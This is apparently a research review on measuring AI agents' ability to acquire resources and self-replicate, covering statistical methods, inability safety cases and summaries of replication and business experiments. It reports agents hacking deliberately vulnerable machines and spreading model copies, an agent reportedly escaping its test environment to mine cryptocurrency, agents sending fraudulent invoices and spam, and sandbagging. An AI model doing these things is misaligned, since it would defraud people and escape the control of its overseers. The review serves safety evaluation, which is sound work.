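The first position has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. Over an infinite list these weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over positions. But they don't depend on the model's chance of making progress. If nearly every sampled action would work, the agent hardly needs an expert and its factor should be close to 1, but the formula still gives 1/2.

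Every step therefore counts as at least one bit, however easy it is. An agent that needs no help in a task with twenty trivial steps gets an estimate of 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. If the expert has to pick the 32nd action on the list at each of two very hard steps, the estimate is also about one in a million. An agent that almost always succeeds can get the same score as one that almost never does, and no later adjustment of the scores can separate the two.

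Højmark and colleagues ran the method on the same ten tasks with 16 possible actions per step. In the "double then double" task, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and continues. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but expert best-of-N estimated a success rate of 0.4%. That is almost exactly 1/2⁸, the estimate the method gives for choosing the first option at each of eight steps. The method estimated 0.2% for the freon task, which the agent completed 91% of the time. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks, even though the researchers had left out the runs in which expert help failed, an omission that would tend to raise the average.

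The researchers also tried a simple fix. At each step, the expert counted how many of ten sampled actions would make progress, used that share as the step's success rate, and continued from the best action. This gave 98% for the doubling task but only 24% for the freon task. The method counts every rejected action as a permanent failure, so it will probably underestimate agents that are good at recovering from mistakes. It also takes a lot of expert time, and two experts could disagree about which actions are promising.

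Evaluators can still use expert help to find out what an agent could do with a little guidance, and whether it can complete the later steps once someone gets it past an obstacle. But the number of bits of help can't be converted into a probability that the agent would succeed alone.

### Rare-event sampling

Engineers have long faced the same problem with bridges and communication networks that rarely fail. Højmark and colleagues note that the milestone method closely resembles subset simulation, a reliability engineering technique that also divides a rare event into a series of more likely ones. They suggest that evaluators borrow other methods for sampling rare events, especially weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't require the agent to follow one route.

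For example, evaluators might start 100 runs of the resource-acquisition chain, each with a weight of 1%. At a checkpoint, ten runs have a working account and 90 don't. The evaluators want to learn more about the promising group, so they copy those ten runs until there are 50 and divide the group's 10% weight equally, giving each run 0.2%. They keep a random 50 of the other 90 runs and divide the remaining 90% among those, giving each 1.8%. All 100 runs then continue, and the evaluators repeat the process at later checkpoints. At the end, they add up the weights of the successful runs.

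If five of the runs with an account succeed, they add 1% to the estimate. If one of the runs without an account also succeeds, perhaps by finding a host that doesn't require an account, it adds another 1.8%, for an estimate of 2.8%. The milestone method would have stopped the runs without an account at the checkpoint and given an estimate of 1%.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models and proves that its estimates are correct on average however the evaluators group the runs, although bad groupings make it less efficient. In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping unfinished stories by the model's internal activity early on, and by a toxicity score later, made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling, which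 just generates complete stories. The method was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling when it used the toxicity score alone, and 0.18 times as efficient when it used random groups.

Importance sampling can give much larger gains. It changes the model to make the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for how much more likely each result has become. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's weights this way and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most easily verified tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, including the computation used to adjust the model.

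However, these tests used small models writing text, and the method would be harder to apply to agents. The correction multiplies together one ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, so small differences can build up over a long run and make the estimate unstable. An agent working for days would write far more tokens than these models did. Outside evaluators also usually can't change the weights of a company's best model.

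Evaluators also struggle to find a signal of progress. As Yang and colleagues explain, an outcome such as an agent deleting important data either happens or doesn't, and there is usually no natural score for partial progress. The ideal score would be the chance of eventual success from the current point, but at the start of a run, that chance is the number evaluators are trying to find. They could train a model to predict it, but they would need examples of success, which are rare by definition.

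No published work seems to have used these methods to estimate how often an agent completes a long task. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) comes close, because it runs many copies of an agent in parallel and repeatedly chooses which unfinished runs to copy, but it does so to improve the agent's performance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models, two of them frontier models, consume extreme amounts of computing resources, but it varies the prompts rather than following an agent through a task.

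Resource acquisition may suit splitting methods better than most agent tasks do, because the seven links already provide a rough measure of progress. The main obstacle is that runs involving real accounts and money are hard to copy. Engineers who use splitting methods on communication networks avoid this problem by using a simulator whose complete state they can save, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes. Evaluators could do something similar with replicas of a payment network and a hosting marketplace, like those that Dogariu and Pouwelse built for their self-funding servers. They could then use the milestones only to decide which runs to copy, so a badly chosen milestone would waste some computing time but wouldn't exclude an agent that found its own way to a server.

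## What repeated failure on subtasks can rule out

If an agent fails every subtask when evaluators test them separately, its developer may want to conclude that it cannot complete the full chain. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, which claims that the system cannot cause the harm even without any safeguards. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), AI developers were then relying mainly on such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that they would matter less as systems crossed dangerous thresholds. Leading agents now pass many of the separate subtasks of resource acquisition, so the argument applies mostly to weaker models and to the few subtasks that strong agents still fail.

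Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for cyberattacks, but its main requirements also apply to resource acquisition. The tests must be close enough to the real task that failing them means the risk is low. Evaluators must also get the model to perform as well as it can. They should test the easiest ways of causing harm first, because an agent that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. Here, that means testing the agent on the hosting company with the fewest checks.

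### One attempt and many attempts

At 97.5% confidence, ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above 31%. The agent's success rate may not be zero, since an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

An agent outside the laboratory can also keep trying. If it has a one-in-10,000 chance of completing the chain in one run, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 independent runs, so a safety claim should include the number of attempts it covers.

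Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts a record with no successes (a "clean sheet") can cover. Their example is a task with four milestones from Google DeepMind's 2024 tests, where Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. DeepMind reported an upper bound below one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete run would succeed.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit based on the forty failures is 169 attempts by a simple formula, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only ten attempts, or two or three tries per milestone.

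### Where the two limits come from

If the agent passed each milestone with probability p, the chance of forty failures would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so the forty failures rule out higher rates at 97.5% confidence. The four rates could differ, but for the same chance of forty failures, their product is largest when they are equal. At 8.8% each, the agent would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

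Under full reset, the chance of completing k milestones within B attempts is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The streak of successes could end on any attempt from k to B, which gives B − k + 1 possible positions. Adding the chances for each position cannot underestimate the total chance, so the sum is a strict upper limit, whereas B × p^k was an approximation. With four milestones and 169 attempts, there are 166 positions, so the limit is 166/16,600, or 1%.

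The formula slightly overstates the risk because a streak of successes can begin only when the agent is back at the start. The computer-assisted proof accounts for this by checking the exact risk for every combination of success rates that fits the record. It stops at 185 attempts because at 186, four equal success rates of 8.8% would give a risk just above 1%.

If an agent keeps its progress after a failure, the four successes it needs can fall among ten attempts in 210 ways and among 169 attempts in about 33 million ways. With an 8.8% success rate at each milestone, such an agent would have a better than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. The same forty failures are compatible with a 1% risk of the agent finishing if each failure erases all progress, and with near certainty if progress is kept.

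Extra testing also helps much more under full reset. The table shows the number of attempts covered at the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence, using the simple formula for full reset and an exact calculation for retained progress.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, retained progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
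| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With ten failures at each of the seven links, the same methods give about 10.6 million attempts under full reset and 47 with retained progress. The lower figure suits resource acquisition better, because an agent that fails to rent a server usually still has its wallet and email account.

### What the calculation assumes

The limits hold only under assumptions that the tests don't check. One is the transport assumption, which here requires that the agent's success rate measured from a prepared state be at least as high as its rate from any state it could reach by itself, whatever happened earlier.

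Repeated failure on a subtask may not show that an agent can't do it if the prepared state is harder than the real one. Suppose a human opens a hosting account and gives the agent the login. The hosting company might detect a new device and require a code sent by phone, a check the agent wouldn't have faced if it had opened the account in its own browser. If the agent failed ten times, that check could have caused every failure. A prepared state that is too easy makes estimates of full-chain success too high, but it doesn't undermine a claim of inability.

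The calculation also assumes that the agent must pass every milestone to reach the goal. An agent that fails every wallet test might still pay for a server through ordinary, centralised financial services. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that AI agents use such services through software.

A developer can easily mistake a common route to harm for the only one, as a published safety case shows. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through hidden, misaligned goals because this would require situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital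 sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Both incidents show that one change with privileged access can cause great damage without any concealment, which weakens the claim that stealth is necessary. Because they were accidents, they don't show that Gemini could have done the same. Evaluators of resource acquisition could look for similar counterexamples, such as cases where people or simple programs obtained servers without completing a given link in the chain.

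Attempts must also not share a hidden cause of success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample with two milestones, where the agent keeps its progress and has two attempts. With probability r, a condition fixed at the start of the campaign makes every attempt succeed. Otherwise, every attempt fails. An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh campaigns would measure a success rate of r for each. The agent finishes with probability r, because success at the first milestone guarantees success at the second. An evaluator who assumed the attempts were independent would instead calculate r². If r is 10%, that evaluator would put the risk at 1% when it is really 10%.

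In the seven-link chain, the hidden cause could be an internet address that websites trust. Treating attempts as independent produces a much larger error with four milestones. If all four depended on such an address and 8.8% of campaigns had one, forty tests in fresh campaigns would still all fail 2.5% of the time. The agent would have an 8.8% chance of finishing in four attempts, whereas the calculation for independent attempts would give 0.006%.

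Testing the milestones separately gains nothing over testing the whole chain if there is no restriction on shared causes of failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier reliability research with a formula that would limit the chance of one uninterrupted pass only to about 9% after forty failed milestone tests. Forty failed full runs would limit it just as well. If evaluators ran all forty tests from one address that websites distrusted, the failures would amount to little more than a single observation.

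Finally, the agent must not improve during the campaign. An agent that works for weeks can save notes about which sites rejected it, and its operator can improve the software or switch to a new model. A new model can succeed where the old one always failed. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into a simulated company network, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend stating how long such a case stays valid and what observations would invalidate it. For an agent with internet access, those observations should include the release of a stronger model that it could switch to.

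### Failures that somebody could easily fix

Ten failures are also weak evidence that an agent lacks an ability if a small change would have turned them into successes, so evaluators need to read each failed run to find out why it failed. Some causes have little to do with ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal that light training would remove, or an agent that submits its work unchecked with most of its budget left. In these cases, evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the test, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

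Other failures, such as losing track of the goal or misunderstanding a technical idea, have no obvious remedy. Evaluators should still try to reduce them with better prompts, tools and training on a separate set of practice tasks. Any that remain in the real test count as failures.

A third kind of failure is easy to fix for one task, but the fix might not help with others. Suppose the agent's browser can't display a particular sign-up page. Special code for that page would solve the problem there but not on the next site. Evaluators measuring general ability could reasonably leave this failure in the score. In a test of resource acquisition, however, the cautious choice is to fix the problem, because somebody who wanted the agent to succeed could write the code in an afternoon.

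When a website detects and blocks an agent as an automated visitor, the failure should count in a test of resource acquisition, provided that the agent would meet the same block in real use. Getting past such blocks is part of acquiring resources. In a general test, the block is a fault in the test because it has nothing to do with the skill that evaluators want to measure.

Suppose evaluators record ten failures at the account link and then find that a broken browser tool caused six of them. The four remaining informative failures by themselves rule out only success rates above about 60%, so the evaluators should repair the tool and run more tests. But they can't simply change the number of tests or the rule for passing after seeing the results, because the 97.5% confidence level in the clean-sheet calculation depends on fixing both in advance.

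A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on examples of successful work to reveal hidden ability. They add that the training could miss some ability if the examples are poor, or if attackers have better data than the evaluators.

### How much computing the agent may use

Most tests stop an agent after a certain number of tokens, steps or hours. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that these limits were causing agents to fail tasks they could otherwise solve. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that also tests AI systems, and found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the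 success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Even at the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The chance of ten straight failures would be 60% with the smaller budget and 3% with the larger one. Ten failures at a low limit can therefore support a safety claim only about attempts with the same limit, and a well-funded user has no reason to stay within it.

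AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect of token budget on a model's time horizon, the length of cyber task it can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

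Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. By AISI's estimate, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Separate tests have an advantage over full runs here, because a budget that is too small for the whole chain may be ample for a subtask such as opening an account. If an agent fails at a short subtask with plenty of tokens left, the limit probably didn't cause the failure.

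Larger token budgets don't improve scores much on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from its usual level to a much larger one added about 12 percentage points to scores on both difficult mathematics problems and expert-level academic questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks whose usual limit was already around 16 million tokens, raising the limit to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Scores on medical conversations barely changed.

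AISI suggests that more computing helps an agent most when it can check its own work. If so, a larger computing budget should help an agent install a model, because the agent can see immediately whether the program runs. It should help less with finding a client, who might answer days later or never. This is an informed guess, since none of these benchmarks tests resource acquisition.

McFadyen and colleagues also show how to tell whether a limit caused a failure. In one condition, the software told the models whether each answer was right and let them try again. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of failed runs had used up their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% had, and nearly all the others stopped because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. When many failed runs have used up their tokens, evaluators should raise the limit before they call the model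 incapable. Repeating the same answer is better evidence of inability, though a different approach or better tools might still get the agent past the obstacle.

Letting models submit more than one answer raised success by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On the academic questions, it added 25 points when models were told whether they were right and 9 when they weren't. Several steps in the full chain give this kind of feedback automatically. For example, an agent can see whether a payment went through. A subtask test that accepts only the first submission could therefore record failures that an agent would correct in real use.

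Many short runs are also no substitute for a few long ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten runs, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved slightly fewer of the mathematics problems than they did with one long run, though with only twelve problems the difference could be chance. Even so, an evaluator who splits the budget this way records ten times as many failures, each of which is weaker evidence.

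### When one failed link blocks the chain

Today's agents are more likely to fail at one or two links than at all seven. The clean-sheet calculation then rules out much less, because it has only one or two low success rates to multiply. Suppose an agent completes every link except the identity check. Its chance of finishing the chain is the chance that it ever passes that check. To show with 97.5% confidence that this chance is at most 1%, evaluators would need about 370 straight failures if the agent gets one attempt at the check, and about 37,000 if it gets 100.

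Few evaluators could run that many tests on a real company's identity check. To show convincingly that one subtask blocks the full chain, they therefore need to explain why the agent fails, as well as count its failures. Suppose a company requires a live video call in which an employee compares the customer's face with a government record. An agent with no legal identity can't pass honestly, even with a larger token budget. Ten failures with this explanation are better evidence than a hundred unexplained failures to fill in a form.

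Even then, the identity check blocks the chain only if every affordable host requires it and the agent can't get a person to pass it instead. An agent that starts with no money and can't earn any is also blocked, unless it can persuade someone to pay or can use computing power without paying for it.

The strongest obstacles may come from other people's control over the agent, since that control doesn't depend on the agent lacking skill. Qu and colleagues note that an agent with enough money may still depend on a single host, which can shut it down, or on an account tied to someone's identity. The host's control lasts only until the agent can move, so evaluators who rely on it should test whether the agent can rent another server and restart itself there before the host shuts down the first.

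## What end-to-end runs have shown

Several research teams have tested part of that move by having an agent start a model on a second machine. Others have given agents a computer and some money and told them to earn more. Researchers often call these runs end-to-end, but each covers only part of the seven-link chain, so its success rate applies only to the links the agent had to complete.

### Copying a model to a machine within reach

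In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University gave 32 language models ten trials each at making a working copy of themselves. They connected every model to the same software for running commands. A trial succeeded if the copied model and the copied agent software were both running on the target machine and answered requests. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven of ten trials.

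Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good personal computer, but Pan and colleagues give its success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another.

The researchers named the first of the task's four milestones "resource acquisition". The instructions gave the agent the address of a login service and an ID and password for it. Once the agent logged in, the service started a container with one GPU on the researchers' own server. A person can do all this with two commands. The agent didn't have to pay anything, and no company could turn it away, so this was about the easiest possible version of the fifth link. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the computing power, and treat acquiring resources and copying oneself as separate abilities.

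The other three milestones were transferring the files, starting the model and starting the agent software. Together they test the sixth link fairly thoroughly. The agents had no written procedure, and the researchers had left some necessary packages off the list of software to install. In one successful trial, the agent tried to start the model with a command that the machine couldn't find. It fixed that, guessed the wrong location for a program, read the file to see why the guess was wrong, and searched until it found the right location. Agents with stronger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, got past about 90% of the obstacles they met.

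In additional runs, an agent using Qwen2.5-72B copied itself to machines with missing software tools, occupied network ports or too little disk space. Agents seem to recover well from problems when installing a model.

### Whether developers had underestimated their models

Pan and colleagues at Fudan argue that developers' subtask tests had understated models' ability to self-replicate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested models that ranked higher on public leaderboards than the ones Pan's team used, found that they failed important replication subtasks, and judged the risk to be minimal. If weaker models can replicate themselves from start to finish, the developers presumably failed to draw out what the stronger ones could do. Pan's team suspects that differences in scaffolding explain the gap. Their scaffolding made the model write down what it understood, what was missing, what it had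 learned and its next three steps before each action. The developers had published too little about their own scaffolding for anyone to compare the two.

The argument works only if both sets of tests measured the same thing. Pan and colleagues say the tests did, and match each of their milestones to tasks from DeepMind, OpenAI and METR in a table. Some of the matches are poor. For passing authentication, the table pairs the Fudan login with OpenAI's task of creating a Bitcoin wallet. Logging in with a password from the instructions is much easier than setting up a wallet, and an agent might manage either one without the other.

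The installation tasks are more alike, but it's unclear which is harder. OpenAI's agents had to build their own container for Mistral 7B. The Fudan agents started with a folder that held the model, a script for starting it and a program for starting the agent, all of which already worked on the first machine. But they had to move the agent software as well as the model, and the copy had to keep working if the original stopped. So a complete run can be easier than a subtask in some respects if the agent begins with a working example.

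The grading may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI read the runs that had passed its automatic checks and found major parts missing. Some agents had installed an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI therefore did not count the main tasks as passed, although its models did well on the simplified versions.

A fair comparison would give the same models both tasks with the same scaffolding. OpenAI's o1 could not have attempted the Fudan task because its weights were on OpenAI's servers, but the Qwen models could have attempted something like OpenAI's. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from poor elicitation rather than easier conditions. The Fudan results are good evidence that some mid-sized open models could install a copy of themselves on a machine they were allowed to use, and that developers should have taken the sixth link more seriously.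 They provide no evidence about whether those models could have paid for the machine.

### Copying across vulnerable machines

The research group Palisade tested a harder version of the fifth link in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The agent received no login for the target machine. It had to gain control of the machine, copy a model and its software there, and get the model to answer requests. The researchers supplied the machines, deliberately made them vulnerable, left out the defences a company would normally have, and told the agent which machine to target.

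News coverage focused on the rise in success from 6% to 81% within a year, which matches the study's counts. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in two of 36 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 73% of runs when its four refusals are counted. Refusals lower the success rate more for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which declined in 46 of 82 runs. Its success rate is 33% excluding refusals and 15% including them.

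The counts for each milestone show where the improvement came from.

| Share of runs, without refusals | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the target machine | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Agent has copied the model there | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Agent has started the model server | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Model answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

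All three models gained control of the machine in nearly every run, so the whole rise in success came from copying and starting the model. Opus 4.5 was far better at this than Opus 4, but only six of the 26 servers it started answered a request, which held its complete success rate to 16%. For Opus 4.6, 29 of 34 servers answered.

A score that gave equal credit for each of the last three milestones would have risen from 13% to 58% and then to 91%. The complete success rate rose by about 10 percentage points in the first interval and 64 in the second, so partial credit would have given earlier warning than complete runs alone.

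The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. This is enough for the sixth link, which requires only a useful model. But after Opus 4.6 finishes, further progress depends on the Qwen model, which completed the same task in only 19% of its runs.

The main difficulty was the handover between two agents. For the open models, the researchers used one agent to gain control of the machine and another to install the model. The first agent was supposed to start the second and pass on the login. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of those 30. The newer and smaller Qwen3.6-27B started its second agent in 27 of 28 cases and had more trouble starting the model server. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that took too long and to agents running out of room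 for text. An evaluator who tested only the two halves separately could have missed the failures to start the second agent.

The study also shows that agents can skip a milestone. On a second target machine, Qwen3.5-122B passed one milestone in 90 of 114 runs and the next in 107, because some agents found a route around the first. Dividing 107 by 90 gives the second milestone an impossible success rate of 119%. The milestone method stops every run that misses a required milestone, so its estimate of the share of runs that gained control of the machine would have been at most 79%, compared with a true share of 94%.

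The researchers tested whether the copies could make further copies by saving machines that an agent had set up successfully and starting new runs from them. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one in 1,000 chance of three copies in a row with one attempt at each.

Qwen3.6-27B made three copies in a row without human help, spreading across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that the whole sequence is possible, but Air and colleagues report only one such chain and no success rate. At the 33% rate this model had on the first target, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the run may have been lucky, or the conditions may have been a little easier.

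An agent that takes over someone else's machine can skip the first four links, since it needs no account, money, wallet or identity check. It also pays no bill, though the owner can shut the machine down. Air and colleagues expect the hardest part in practice to be finding servers with a suitable GPU that an agent can reach and break into, but they did not test this.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a similar prototype built by researchers in Toronto and Cambridge and at the software company ServiceNow. The prototype ran its model on the GPUs of the machines it had reached, so it too did not need to earn or rent anything.

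### Small models on cheap devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman considered whether a small model could get around the shortage of GPU servers by running on poorly protected household devices. Their main experiments answered separate questions, but readers can easily mistake the experiments for a single run.

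The researchers first tested whether such devices could run a useful model at all. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. People set this up by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. The experiment therefore shows that the hardware can run the model, but it did not test an agent.

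The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, writing a million tokens would take about a month. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, although some of those are tokens the model reads, which is usually faster than writing them. A model running this way would struggle to earn anything by working for clients.

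Even large numbers of infected devices would provide relatively little computing power. According to the same news report, the researchers calculated that two million infected boxes would have about the computing power of 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour. The boxes' advantage would be that no single company could switch them off.

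The second experiment did test agents. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and instructed an agent on the network to spread a model to all of them. Of the open models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It spread a separate model with 8 billion parameters rather than copying itself.

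*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) lists other limits that the researchers state. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The devices also had an open connection that required no login, so the researchers regard the result as an upper bound on real-world success. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

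Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected more strongly. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed", because the researchers' software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the machines had no login. The missing login is a serious objection to using the result as a measure of ability. The instruction to spread matters less, because someone could give a real agent the same instruction.

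The failures of the smaller models are the most useful result for comparing individual steps with full chains. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. On the sixth link alone, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. An evaluator who saw only that score might have expected much more success on the full sequence.

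The researchers also had small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that this raised success at setting up a model from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Such gains violate the clean-sheet calculation's assumption that an agent does not improve during a campaign. Estimates based on first attempts could therefore be too low for a persistent agent that keeps good records.

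Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call the estimate rough. Even if it is right, a small model would still have to get into devices that require a login and then run on them without a separate server.

### Three days in business

The copying experiments did not test whether agents can earn money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the firm's own trial of this, in which seven agents worked for 72 hours, each using a different leading model. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen 3.8. Each agent received an unlocked Mac mini, $300 in a real bank account, a Stripe account for taking payments, an email address and browsing tools that could get past CAPTCHAs. The firm told them to make as much money as they could.

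None of the agents found a customer. The only revenue was $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. The agents sent 2,797 emails and bought advertisements that people saw 76 times, and 11 real visitors came to their sites. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100.

The agents could build things to sell, at least in outline. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public software projects, Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite job seekers' CVs, and GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages that weren't attracting customers. The Qwen agent also persuaded someone to recommend its service publicly in exchange for a free audit, which was useful but brought in no money.

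The agents readily changed tactics when something blocked them, often in ways that would have ended a longer run. When the Qwen agent reached its email limit, it paid for another mailing service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then found that Stripe would email invoices for it, and sent 50, totalling $12,350, to people who had not ordered anything, for work it had not done.

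The Grok agent did the same on a smaller scale, with $81 in invoices. It had already emailed job seekers so often that one of them complained on a public forum of getting about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

If someone had paid one of those invoices by mistake, a test that counted only revenue would have recorded a success. That would be the right result for an evaluator worried about agents acquiring resources, since an agent can also buy servers with fraudulent income. But complaints can lead a payment company to close an account and return the money, so a three-day test could credit an agent with income that it would lose in the second week.

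Almost every agent also spent most of its time asleep. The one using Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight, over half of the trial. Waiting can be sensible when an agent has written to possible clients and has nothing else to do. It also reduces spending on model use, which was the largest cost, though it would not reduce the cost of a rented server.

The $300 would not have covered these agents' costs. Model use came to around $2,800 in total, and the firm paid for it separately. If the agents had paid for it themselves and spent at the average rate, each would have run out of money after about 48 hours. To break even, each would have needed to earn about $150 a day from the first day.

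An agent running its own small model would have lower bills. Air and colleagues put the cost of a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so $300 would last six to twelve days. The agent would have more time to find a client but a weaker model to do the work.

The trial is fairly weak evidence that agents cannot earn money. Seven failures rule out only success rates above 41%, and that calculation treats seven different models as one and includes two runs that the firm cut short. The trial also had no human comparison. A person with $300, no reputation and three days might well earn nothing, and it is hardly surprising that GPT-5.6 Sol got no reply to 20 unsolicited messages. The firm chose which episodes to highlight, but it published the full record of every run, so others can check its account.

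### Other ways to earn

Other business trials have given agents more to start with. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business over many simulated months. When it appeared in 2025, the best models usually made a profit but sometimes failed badly. In Project Vend, also in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model made real sales but lost money in its first month.

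Anthropic supplied the shop's premises and a building full of potential customers, and people restocked the shelves. The shop and the Bottleneck Labs trial therefore tested different parts of the second link. The Claude model had to price goods and sell them to people who were already interested, while the Bottleneck agents first had to find interested people. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025 and would probably run the shop better, but we still would not know whether they could find customers by themselves.

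An agent with computing power can also try to earn money by mining cryptocurrency, which pays for computation and involves no clients, invoices or complaints. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba, who said an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining reverses the order of the chain, because the agent gets the computing power first and the money afterwards. Mining on a rented GPU may earn less than the rent, in which case it would help only an agent that uses somebody else's machine for free.

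### Which links the agents completed

The table shows what the agents did in the main experiments. "Supplied" means the researchers provided the link's result, and "left out" means the agent did not need the link.

| Link | Fudan copying test | Palisade copying test | Anthropic TV boxes | Anthropic device network | Bottleneck business trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Account | Supplied | Left out | Left out | Left out | Mostly supplied; one agent also subscribed to a mailing service |
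| 2. Money | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | $300 supplied; agents tried to earn more and failed |
| 3. Wallet | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Bank and payment accounts supplied |
| 4. Identity | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Supplied with the accounts |
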